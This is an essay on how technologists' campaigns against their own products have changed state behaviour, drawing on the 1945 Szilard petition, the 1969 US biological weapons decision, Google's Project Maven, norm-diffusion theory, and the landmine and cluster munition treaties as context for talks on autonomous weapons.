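# When technologists' campaigns against their own products change what states do

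## Who the insiders are and what counts as a change in state behaviour

In insider advocacy, people who build a technology try, publicly or privately, to get governments or their own employers to restrict it. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project did this in 1945, scientists did it against biological weapons in the 1960s, and AI researchers and technology workers have done it since 2015.

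The two older cases ended differently. In 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which asked President Truman not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had seen the full surrender terms and refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did not send the petition to the War Department until August, and an assistant there filed it as "Secret". It reached neither Truman nor the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson (Nuclear Museum, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons. His adviser Henry Kissinger had been in touch with Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against such weapons (Nixon Foundation, *The Biological Weapons Convention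 Yet Another Nixon Legacy*, 2012). The United States destroyed its entire stockpile over the next three years (Issues in Science and Technology, *Biological warfare*).

### Who counts as an insider

Insiders are the researchers, engineers and other employees who make a technology, the founders of the firms that sell it, and the companies themselves. Their rank matters little. Szilard was chief physicist of the Chicago laboratory, but the co-signers of his petition included junior chemists, research assistants, a technician and an army sergeant.

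*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a survey of campaigns between 2013 and 2019, uses a broader definition. Its "AI community" includes NGO workers and campaigners as well as researchers and engineers. That is too broad for asking whether makers can change what states do, because it mixes the makers with the people whose results should be compared with theirs. It is also unclear how closely someone must have worked on a product to count as an insider. Meselson was a university biologist, not a weapons builder, and an AI researcher who signs a letter against autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention) may never have worked on a weapon. Such people still belong among the insiders, because their field supplies the knowledge, and often the trained staff, that a state needs to build what they want restricted. Their claim to inside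 knowledge is weaker than that of Szilard, who had worked on the bomb itself.

An outside campaign group has to rely mostly on publicity and persuasion. Insiders also have expertise, access, the power to withhold work, and a stake in the product.

Their expertise is scarce in government. Vignard (2018), in *Manifestos and open letters*, noted that only a few national delegations to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons included technical experts in AI or robotics. Researchers can tell diplomats which technical problems remain unsolved, such as explaining the output of a black-box system or keeping it from failing in surroundings its designers did not expect.

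Insiders' access to decision-makers is uneven. Belfield found that AI researchers could reach top decision-makers in both companies and governments. Szilard reached James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to share Szilard's memorandum with Truman. Outsiders have arguably made better use of their access to the Geneva talks than insiders have. Vignard called the talks "refreshingly open" to nongovernmental observers by the standards of arms control, yet few scientists attended unless the organisers had asked them to speak.

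Refusing to work is the only form of pressure that outsiders cannot use at all. Engineers can stop or slow a project this way if their employer has trouble replacing them. In 2020 Belfield thought AI specialists were hard to replace, and some earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year with little or no industry experience. But estimates of the number of specialists ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000, so any claim that they were scarce is uncertain, and Belfield expected the supply to grow.

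An insider's stake in the product can make officials trust a warning more or less. They may suspect a company of wanting rules that will hurt its rivals more than itself. They may also take a warning more seriously because the insider could lose a career by speaking up. The Nuclear Museum reports that few signers of Szilard's petition could keep working in the weapons industry after the war, often because they could not get security clearance. Gene Dannen, a biographer of Szilard, found two lists in the same archive file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". He concluded that officials had probably used the lists for retaliation.

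### Employers, governments and international bodies

Insiders can target their employer, a national government or an international body, and the choice of target matters for judging results. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used AI to analyse drone footage. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. This changed Google's behaviour but not that of the Defense Department, which kept the programme and could hire another firm, most likely one with less to fear from public opinion. Belfield observes that Google depends on ordinary people using its services, whereas Palantir, a data analysis company, relies on a smaller number of large clients. Two Google employees who circulated a letter against a censored search engine that the company had planned for China saw the limits of this method,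 complaining of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

Wins against employers, however many, do not make the state accept a limit. Belfield offers an argument that such wins can add up to a win against the state, in which military AI in the United States has three veto players, meaning actors who must all agree before anything changes: employees, managers and the government. On this view, if the employees refuse, the leading AI firms do not start building weapons. But this works only while the government has no other supplier, and even then the state still wants the weapon and will have it as soon as someone agrees to build it.

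The scientists who petitioned the President in 1945 worked for the government. The Army ran the bomb project, so their petition had to go up the chain of command, through a general who did not want the President to read it. Most AI researchers work for private companies or universities and can write to a government without going through their managers, although non-disclosure agreements restrict what many of them can say.

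International bodies can do only what their member governments let them do. For autonomous weapons, the main one has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty with 128 member states, which meet in Geneva. The convention is a framework. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in five separate protocols on particular types of weapon, and members can negotiate new ones (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*). Members decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022), the body in which members discuss autonomous weapons, adopted its reports under the same rule. By contrast, members of the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many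 smaller explosives) can settle matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, under rules of procedure that UNODA publishes.

In November 2026, a clear majority of CCW members backed negotiations on a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, but under the consensus rule they needed Russia and the United States to agree. To keep those two states on board, the majority gave up one phrase after another on the last night of the conference, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By 3:30 in the morning, a plan to "negotiate" a protocol had become a plan to "elaborate" an "instrument". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, so this detailed account is not neutral. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and members will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN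 arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Five levels of state response

To say that a state changed its behaviour could mean that a minister gave a speech or that soldiers emptied a bunker. It helps to divide state responses into five levels:

1. Attention: the state takes up the subject. In 2013 the members of the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records.
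2. A stated position: the government declares what it wants. Austria and six other states proposed in 2026 that the CCW negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.
3. A commitment or law: the state binds itself. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons.
4. Changed practice: the state does something different. The United States destroyed its biological weapons stockpile.
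5. Practice that survives a new government or a new threat: no president since Nixon has restarted the offensive biological weapons programme.

A change in state behaviour counts only if it moves towards the restriction that the insiders asked for. At the 2026 conference the United States said it preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, which does not count as a success for people who want a treaty. Repeating an old promise does not count either. In his 1969 remarks Nixon reaffirmed that the United States would never be the first to use lethal chemical weapons and extended the promise to chemical weapons that incapacitate, but only the extension was a change.

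States can be at different levels on the same issue, and a stated position can be weaker than it looks. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots announced its latest tally in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one, and a government that is open to negotiating hasn't committed to anything.

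States move through these stages at uneven speeds. In 1969 the United States went from an internal review to a presidential commitment in well under a year. The CCW has held talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 but, as a body, has still not moved past the attention stage.

### Three tests of influence

A state that has clearly changed its practice may have done so for reasons unrelated to the campaign. To judge whether the campaign contributed, we can ask whether the change came after it, whether records show officials responding to it, and whether the change would probably have happened anyway.

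The easiest test is whether the campaign came before the decision, and a surprising number of claims fail it. AI researchers published their first big open letter against autonomous weapons in July 2015, so it cannot be why CCW members took up the subject in 2013. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which launched early in 2013, could be. Passing this test proves little, since many things happen before any decision.

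Records settle the question of influence for the 1945 petition, which never reached the people who could have acted on it. The records for 1969 are plentiful but harder to interpret. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists some thirty documents, including the memorandum in which Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended a review, the minutes of the National Security Council and the final decision. A memorandum that cited the scientists, or repeated an argument that only they had made, would be strong evidence of influence. Meselson does not appear in the list's summaries, but most are only a sentence or two long and the full papers may well mention him. Recollections and press stories are less reliable than records. Just after the announcement, Meselson (1969) wrote that The New York Times had called him Kissinger's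 close friend and neighbour in Cambridge, but that he did not know where in Cambridge Kissinger had lived.

The hardest question is whether the change would have happened anyway, and the answer is nearly always a matter of probability. In the 1969 case there are good reasons to think it would have. The Defense Secretary had asked for the review, the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that biological weapons were unnecessary, and Britain had already put forward a draft treaty against them. But the American programme had just come to fruition after 25 years, and governments do not often give up a weapon at that point. Insiders can also affect when a state acts, or how far it goes, without being the reason it acts.

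Campaigns tend to report their strength in signatures, but a signature count meets none of these tests. People sign before any decision is made, so the count cannot show that a decision followed. Nor can it show what officials read or thought, or what they would have done if no one had signed. Similar counts have also preceded different outcomes. More than 5,000 scientists signed the petition against biological weapons that Meselson promoted, and the United States gave those weapons up. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons when Belfield counted, and eleven years after the letter there is no ban. At Google, 3,000 signatures were enough, but the signers were people the company needed.

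A low count of signatures can also mislead. In 1945 the military stopped the circulation of Szilard's petition at Oak Ridge, another Manhattan Project site, on the grounds that the text implied that a usable bomb existed. Many workers could not have considered signing because they did not know what they were building. Counts also leave out everyone who disagrees. Vignard noted that not all scientists were convinced of the dangers of autonomous weapons, and that those who were had been the most vocal.

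Signatures can indicate how united a profession is, and Belfield includes cohesion among the conditions under which experts persuade governments. But officials can easily ignore a letter. Vignard warned that manifestos sent from afar "risk being dismissed as advocacy", and urged scientists to register as observers, go to Geneva and take part in the talks.

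## How a new norm spreads between states

Much of the argument in Geneva over autonomous weapons is about a norm, meaning a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor, here usually states. The most influential account of how norms spread is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. It describes a life cycle with three stages. First a few people persuade some states to accept a norm, then those states press the others to follow, and finally hardly anyone thinks of questioning it.

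A norm differs from other rules because people attach a moral judgement to it, praising those who keep it and disapproving of those who break it. Researchers can call something a norm without approving of it. Slavery, for example, rested on norms, since many people, including many who owned no slaves, thought it appropriate.

### Emergence

At first, a new norm spreads mainly through the efforts of norm entrepreneurs, the people or groups who try to persuade others to accept it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promoted the first Geneva Convention. Commanders regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

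Finnemore and Sikkink doubt that ordinary self-interest can explain why norm entrepreneurs act, and point to empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. They add that many entrepreneurs act on a new understanding of their interests. Suffragists, for example, thought the vote was in women's interests when most women still needed convincing. Because existing norms define proper behaviour, entrepreneurs sometimes have to behave improperly. Suffragettes broke windows, refused to pay taxes and went on hunger strike, and the punishment they risked helped make their point.

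Entrepreneurs also need an organisation from which to promote the norm. Some build their own, as Dunant did. Others work from an existing one, whose other business affects what it will promote. Economists at the World Bank, for example, resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. An organisation gives campaigners information and access to officials and the press, but rarely a way to force a powerful state to agree, so they have to persuade, and expertise helps. During the clean-up of the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and to staff them with like-minded ecologists.

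Before a norm can spread widely, states usually have to write it into treaties or the rules of international organisations. Written rules specify what counts as a violation and how states will respond.

### Women's suffrage and the tipping point

A norm reaches its tipping point when enough states, including enough critical ones, back it for others to follow without domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. They date the campaign from the Seneca Falls Convention, held in the United States in 1848. Twenty states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, 82 years later, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

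The reasons for adopting suffrage changed too. Finnemore and Sikkink rely on a statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, who found that before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but that after 1930 some countries did. New Zealand, Australia and Finland went first. The United States and Britain, both great powers, followed ten to twenty years later, although some of the original campaigners were American and British.

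Pressure from other states probably explains only part of this increase. If twenty states were about a third of all states in 1930, there were about sixty in total, so the 68 adopters by 1950 must include countries that did not yet exist in 1930. A new state writing its first constitution has no old voting law to defend. The Second World War also took place in those twenty years, and Finnemore and Sikkink think that major wars lead governments to look for new norms.

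They offer two tentative hypotheses about the tipping point. The first is that it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Besides suffrage, they cite the landmine ban, which had about sixty state supporters shortly before the rush to join the treaty in 1997. The second is that some states matter much more than others. A critical state is one without which the norm's purpose fails, such as a major producer or user of a weapon. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines. A state can also matter because of its moral standing, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without every critical state, as the landmine norm did without the United States.

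### Cascade and internalization

After the tipping point, the norm spreads rapidly among states in a norm cascade. The norm leaders, the states that adopted the norm early, try to socialize the rest by teaching and pressing them to behave as members of the group should. They praise and criticise other governments, and sometimes add sanctions or rewards. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore think "contagion" is too passive a word for this process. International organisations and campaigners also take part. After states signed the first Geneva Convention, for example, the ICRC helped them teach the rules to their soldiers, and collected and published information about violations.

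Governments give in to this pressure partly because they want legitimacy. A state with a bad name loses trust and credibility abroad, and it may also lose support at home, since citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it. Governments also want to conform to show that they belong. Leaders want esteem, both from others and in their own eyes, and campaigners exploit this by publicising the gap between a leader's words and actions. The evidence for conformity and esteem comes largely from psychological research on individuals, which Finnemore and Sikkink admit is difficult to extend to states.

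In the last stage, internalization, states follow the norm automatically and no longer debate it. Few people now discuss whether women should vote or whether armies should spare medical staff. Internalization happens largely through professions. Medical schools train doctors to value life above all else, while armies train soldiers to sacrifice life for strategic goals. Professionals bring such values into the government departments they staff, as lawyers have done with legal norms in the European Union. Habit also leads to internalization, but more indirectly. Officials who often cooperate on technical tasks come to trust one another, which can change what they regard as appropriate without anyone campaigning for it.

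Many norms never reach a tipping point, and states can weaken or abandon a norm they once accepted.

### What gives a norm a better chance

Finnemore and Sikkink collect several conditions for success from other researchers. A clear, specific norm is more likely to succeed than a vague or complicated one. Norms that protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm spread easily between cultures, especially when a short causal chain makes it clear who caused the harm. Norms about legal equality also spread easily. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance campaign against alcohol, which many of the same people ran, never reached a tipping point. Norms against smoking grew much stronger once people learned how second-hand smoke harms bystanders.

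A new norm also spreads more easily if it fits one that people already hold. Campaigners against "female circumcision" had little success, because many people approve of circumcising boys. They had far more success when they called the practice mutilation and presented it as violence against women.

Whether a state adopts a norm depends on the state as well as the norm. Governments should be most receptive when they are short of legitimacy, for instance during domestic turmoil, or when they feel insecure about their international standing. Amy Gurowitz uses this argument to explain why Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees. Norms also spread more easily from countries that others regard as successful.

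How well a new norm fits existing ones depends partly on its campaigners. Richard Price, who studied the prohibition of chemical weapons, argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others that states still allow. In his account, their link with poison, which states had already prohibited, helped to sustain the ban. But people had to make that link and keep making it.

### Norms and behaviour

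Finnemore and Sikkink insist on measuring a norm separately from whether states obey it. If researchers identified norms by obedience, the claim that norms cause obedience would be true by definition, and nobody could test it.

One sign of a new norm is how governments justify themselves. When the United States went on using landmines in South Korea, it explained why it had to. It would have had no need to do so without an emerging norm against the mines. A government's excuses for breaking a norm can therefore confirm that the norm exists. Compliance, however, doesn't prove that a ban had any effect, since a state that never wanted the weapon will comply anyway. On the five levels of state response, an excuse is at most evidence of a stated position. Showing that practice has changed takes evidence about stockpiles, orders and budgets.

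### Gatekeepers

Most causes never get this far, because no established organisation takes them up. The political scientist Charli Carpenter (2011), in *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks in Battle*, a post about her article *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, noted that campaigns since the early 1990s had led to bans on several weapons, while at least as many comparable weapons had escaped attention. She compared two that campaigners had taken up, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that they had not, depleted uranium ammunition and autonomous weapons. She argued that the best-connected organisations in a network choose the issues. The support of these gatekeepers largely decides whether an issue gets international attention.

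Autonomous weapons soon moved from the neglected issues in Carpenter's comparison to the adopted ones, and the way this happened supports her argument. She told the story in the opening pages of her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014), which she previewed on the blog Duck of Minerva. Academics had been raising the alarm since 2004, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey and his colleagues had promoted a ban since 2007. In 2009 many people at leading disarmament organisations found the idea amusing, and one of them said, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." As late as spring 2011 no non-governmental organisation had formally put the subject on its agenda. Then the ICRC's president acknowledged the ethical problems in a speech late in 2011, and in 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report that called for a ban. Within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new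 campaign. By mid-May 2013, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, 29 organisations had signed up.

By 2012 the cause had gained a gatekeeper's backing, but its merits had not obviously changed, because the weapons were still mostly hypothetical. This does not explain why the gatekeepers changed their minds. *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) draws on focus groups with people who work in such organisations. When these practitioners judged particular causes, they most consistently mentioned the nature of the issue and the relations within their own network, and less consistently the political context and the qualities of the entrepreneur.

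In *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) think that Carpenter overrates the large organisations. They traced the membership of six disarmament campaigns, using interviews, links between websites and the careers of individual campaigners. A small group of professionals repeatedly held central positions as they moved between employers, and steered their organisations towards issues that suited their own expertise and ambitions. On this account, a campaign starts when the previous one has freed up staff and money, or when several groups are competing to be first.

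Killer robots are a good test of the two explanations because the issue had so little else in its favour. It had no victims to show, no simple message and no government sponsor. Some humanitarians even thought that robots might reduce civilian harm, and two other weapons campaigns were already absorbing attention and money. The explanations are compatible, since Human Rights Watch could be decisive in 2012 because of the people who worked there. Under either one, professional campaigners decided whether to take up the issue, and the scientists who had raised it spent years waiting for them.

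### Objections to the model

In practice, the model's biggest weakness is that it cannot predict when a norm will tip, as Finnemore and Sikkink concede. They suggest that when a treaty exists, its entry into force, which requires a set number of ratifications, can stand in for the critical mass. But negotiators may choose that number for reasons unrelated to tipping. The one-third figure also rests on very few cases. The idea of critical states is more useful, because campaigners can list a weapon's producers and users before they begin. Well over a third of the world's states already support or are open to negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the refusal of Russia and the United States still matters more.

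The evidence also has a selection problem. Finnemore and Sikkink generalised from existing case studies, and scholars tend to study campaigns that succeeded. Even if every successful norm had a tireless founder, that would prove little, because the failed ones may have had tireless founders too. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms fail, and their examples include temperance, but one failure is little basis for comparison. Carpenter's research partly addresses this by comparing neglected causes with adopted ones. She concludes that norm entrepreneurs are always necessary but rarely sufficient.

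Other critics object to the tidy sequence of stages. Antje Wiener and other scholars hold that states dispute what a norm means long after they have accepted it. *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* (Romaniuk and Grice, 2018) quotes a similar 1997 remark by Raymond that all norms vary over time in what they mean to a community. Finnemore and Sikkink can reply that they describe new norms as entering a "highly contested" space, and that written rules reduce disagreement about what counts as a violation. This reply answers the critics better for the early stages than for the later ones.

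Two governments could sign the same ban on autonomous weapons and give up quite different things if they define the term differently. A 2012 US Defense Department directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A 2017 British definition covers only systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which excludes most of what anyone could build in the near future.

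In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) make the more radical objection that norms can arise from what armies do, with no campaign or public debate. They distinguish fundamental norms about what is morally right, such as human rights, from procedural norms about what works well in a particular organisation. When an army develops, tests and uses a weapon, it settles on an efficient way of using it, and that way can come to seem right in general. Their main example is the American use of drones. The promise of precise strikes that put no American soldiers at risk became a reason to think the strikes legitimate, and in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, they turn to autonomous weapons and argue that air defence systems, some of which have had autonomous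 features for decades, have already set standards for how much human control is enough.

Practice can also weaken a norm that states have agreed on. Bode and Huelss (2017) cite unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War, which undermined accepted rules on how to fight.

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that new procedures can lead to gradual and "inadvertent" agreement on norms, but they placed this process after the cascade, where it consolidates a norm that campaigners have already won. Bode and Huelss put practice first, and reject the assumption that a norm exists independently of the behaviour it guides. That goes too far, because it leaves no way to tell a norm from a habit. The justification test still works here. A way of using drones has become a norm when governments defend it as proper and others stop objecting. The 2018 article is also more a research programme than a set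 of findings, and much of it concerns how autonomous weapons may affect norms. Still, it identifies a real danger for campaigners, who may win the argument in Geneva after armies have settled the norm among themselves.

### What to expect when a technology's makers campaign

If the model is right, makers should have the most influence early on, especially in their own countries. Before the tipping point, whether a state adopts a norm depends on domestic pressure. The makers of a technology mostly live in the countries that produce it, and those are the critical states. A thousand engineers in a producing country may therefore matter more than the support of a dozen governments that would never have built the technology.

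Technologists who warn about a technology before anyone has used it are usually at a disadvantage, because they have no victims to point to and the causal chain from a laboratory to a harm is often long and technical. They will probably do better campaigning for one narrow, clear prohibition than issuing a general warning, and better still if they can tie it to something states already prohibit. They will probably also make no progress until a gatekeeper adopts their cause, as the roboticists found.

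Once a cascade begins, governments respond mainly to other governments, so makers probably have less influence. They could regain it during internalization if engineers learn in their training that some systems should not be built, much as doctors learn their duties. But makers who campaign against a system while continuing to build it undermine their own cause, because each system they deliver helps to establish what users regard as normal.

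The model does not cover all insider advocacy. It describes how a norm spreads from state to state, but the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 after an internal government review, without waiting for a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink also assumed that campaigners can rarely coerce a powerful state. Engineers whom a government cannot easily replace may be an exception, because they can stop working.

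## How the landmine and cluster munition campaigns moved states

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions both fit Finnemore and Sikkink's model fairly well. Surgeons, deminers, charities and survivors drove both campaigns. Few of the people who made the weapons took part, and the most damaging technical evidence against cluster munitions contradicted what a manufacturer had told its customers.

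### Landmines, from field hospitals to Ottawa

At the start of the 1990s, most governments considered anti-personnel mines unremarkable. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes three beliefs that campaigners had to overturn: that mines were ordinary legal weapons, that they served to defend and protect, and that armies could not do without them.

Field hospitals supplied the first evidence. Robin Coupland, a surgeon with the ICRC, described mine injuries in the *British Medical Journal* in 1991. That year, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights reported that about one Cambodian in 236 was an amputee. Until such reports appeared, governments did not know how many people mines injured or in how many countries. Campaigns published photographs and survivors' stories alongside the figures. According to Rosert and Sauer, they also presented civilians as the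 most likely victims despite data to the contrary.

In October 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which more than a thousand groups eventually joined. Human Rights Watch contributed funding, professional staff and access to officials. The ICRC campaigned in public for the first time in its history, while its diplomats kept talking to governments in private. Some governments acted early. The United States suspended mine exports in 1992, France asked for a conference to review the CCW's weak 1980 rules on mines, and in 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban mines in its own law.

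The review conference ran in three sessions from September 1995 to May 1996. Campaigners could speak and submit papers during the preparations, but only those on a government's delegation could attend the conference sessions. The ICBL used published lists to praise governments that supported a ban and shame those that resisted one. The protocol that the conference adopted left mines legal, but armies had to make them detectable, and had to fence and guard any minefield whose mines did not self-destruct after a time. States that relied on mines could block anything stricter because the CCW decides by consensus. Yet the number of governments calling for a complete ban rose during the talks from about a dozen to about forty.

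Canada invited the pro-ban governments to a meeting in Ottawa that October. Fifty states took part and 24 observed. At the close, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. He had not cleared this with most of the other delegations, and several were dismayed.

Unlike the CCW, the negotiations that followed, known as the Ottawa process, let delegates settle disputes by a two-thirds majority and gave full voting rights only to states that explicitly supported a ban. Other governments could attend as observers, with the same standing as the charities. China, India and Russia did not take part. The United States came to the final negotiating conference, in Oslo in September 1997, and asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before the ban took effect. The others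 refused, the Americans withdrew their proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day without a vote. Although nobody invoked the two-thirds rule, it mattered because it left the United States without a veto to bargain with.

In Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the landmine treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" it that month, which cannot be right. The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, the first day of the sixth month after the fortieth ratification, so the fortieth state must have ratified in September 1998. Only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified on the day they signed. A state that signs a treaty declares an intention, but only ratification fully binds it. The cascade of December 1997 was therefore one of signatures, and ratifications followed over several years, though still faster than for any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

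### Cluster munitions, from Geneva to Dublin

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets, and those that fail to explode can kill people for years afterwards. Campaigners could therefore call cluster munitions "de facto landmines" and appeal to the norm against landmines that many governments had just accepted. Several people who had worked on the landmine campaign helped found the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003.

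Few governments paid much attention to cluster munitions until the summer of 2006, when Israel fired them into southern Lebanon in the last days of its war with Hezbollah. The United Nations estimated that up to four million bomblets landed there. At the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that November, 25 states backed a declaration calling for an agreement to prohibit cluster munitions that cause serious humanitarian harm. The major military powers refused to negotiate such an agreement, and the conference agreed only to more discussion. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, promptly announced that his government would hold its own conference.

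This became the Oslo process, which closely followed the Canadian model. In February 2007, 46 of the 49 states that came to Oslo committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. Further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington drew in more governments, many of them African, and 107 states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed away throughout. As with the landmine treaty, the rules allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote, but no vote was needed.

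| Treaty | Date | States | What they had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | May 1996 | about 40 | Called for a complete ban |
| Landmines | October 1996 | 50 | Took part in the Ottawa conference |
| Landmines | June 1997 | 97 | Signed a declaration in Brussels in favour of a ban treaty |
| Landmines | December 1997 | 122 | Signed the treaty (three also ratified it) |
| Landmines | December 2026 | 162 | Belong to the treaty |
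| Cluster munitions | November 2006 | 25 | Backed the declaration at the CCW |
| Cluster munitions | February 2007 | 46 | Endorsed the Oslo declaration |
| Cluster munitions | May 2008 | 107 | Adopted the text in Dublin |
| Cluster munitions | December 2008 | 94 | Signed the treaty (four also ratified it) |
| Cluster munitions | September 2026 | 112 | Belong to the treaty |

Each row of the table counts a different act, so the rows do not track the growth of a single group of states. Thirteen fewer states signed the cluster munitions treaty when it opened for signature than had adopted it six months earlier. Twelve signatories have still not ratified it, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026 global launch* (2026), an event announcement from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. For both landmines and cluster munitions, though, support roughly doubled within about a year of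 a government taking the talks out of the CCW.

### Generals, engineers and companies against mines

The best-known insiders in the mine campaign were soldiers. In April 1996 fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, signed an open letter to President Clinton in *The New York Times* saying that a ban would be humane and militarily responsible. These officers were insiders only in a loose sense, because soldiers use mines but do not make them. But they had a knowledge of the weapon that diplomats and surgeons lacked, and a defence ministry could hardly call them naive.

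The letter came before a change in American policy. In May 1996 Clinton announced that the United States would seek an international ban, but he kept the right to use mines in Korea. The United States went no further than stating this position. The serving chiefs of staff opposed giving up mines, other retired officers wrote to Clinton to support the chiefs, and in September 1997 he declined to join the treaty. A president has good reason to listen to serving generals over retired ones, because the serving generals will have to fight the next war.

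To challenge the belief that mines were indispensable, the ICRC commissioned a study from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer who had advised the United Nations on demining. It published the study in March 1996 as *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* Blagden examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. A group of serving and retired officers from many countries endorsed his conclusions.

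The study had two weaknesses that defenders of mines could exploit. A weapon can save a platoon without deciding a war, and few weapons below the level of the tank would pass Blagden's test. The ICRC had also been calling for a ban for two years when it published the study. Still, the study forced defence ministries to explain what mines were for, and outside Korea many had trouble doing so.

Manufacturers came under pressure at home. In *Exposing the Source* (1997), Human Rights Watch identified 47 American companies that had made mines or parts for them. Seventeen agreed to give up the business, starting with the electronics company Motorola, and about as many refused. Mine components were a trivial share of sales for most of those that agreed, so the promise cost them little. These promises had even less effect on the government, which already held millions of mines and was ordering few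 new ones.

Italy offers a better example of makers turning against their product. It was a critical state because it was one of the world's largest mine exporters. Vito Alfieri Fontana, an engineer who designed mines at his family's firm in Bari, gave up the trade in the 1990s and later ran demining teams in the Balkans. At Valsella, a mine manufacturer near Brescia, workers led by a union representative, Franca Faita, campaigned for the factory to switch to civilian products. Italy suspended mine production and exports in 1994 and banned the weapon by law in October 1997. The workers' town depended partly on making mines, so their campaign surely made it easier for Italian politicians to act. But Valsella was already short of orders after a scandal over illegal sales to Iraq, and Catholic groups and the Italian branch of the ICBL were pressing parliament at the same time, so it is hard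 to tell how much the makers contributed.

### The M85 bomblet

In the debate over cluster munitions, technical knowledge initially helped the weapon's defenders. Several governments wanted to ban only unreliable bomblets. Their favourite example of a reliable one was the M85, made by Israel Military Industries, which has a back-up fuse meant to destroy the bomblet if it does not explode on impact. The maker put its failure rate at 1 per cent or less. Britain, which had fired M85s in Iraq in 2003, gave up its older cluster munitions in March 2007 but kept the M85.

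Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and Grethe Østern of the charity Norwegian People's Aid checked that figure against M85s used in combat. They counted unexploded bomblets at strike sites in southern Lebanon and compared the counts with the number each shell had carried. In *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, published in December 2007, they concluded that about 10 per cent had failed. Britain had fired roughly 100,000 of these bomblets in Iraq, so that rate would mean about 10,000 left unexploded there instead of about 1,000.

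The gap arose partly from how armies test ammunition. Testers usually fire new, well-kept shells onto hard, flat ground, but in war old shells land on slopes, in trees and in soft soil. The back-up fuse also began to burn only after the bomblet armed, so it did not work in bomblets that never armed.

The study reached delegates as the Oslo process met in Vienna, and it greatly weakened the case for exempting a weapon because of its advertised reliability. The Dublin text has no failure-rate threshold. It exempts only munitions that contain fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must weigh more than four kilograms, aim at a single target, and have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation devices. The M85 meets almost none of these conditions, and Britain gave it up in Dublin.

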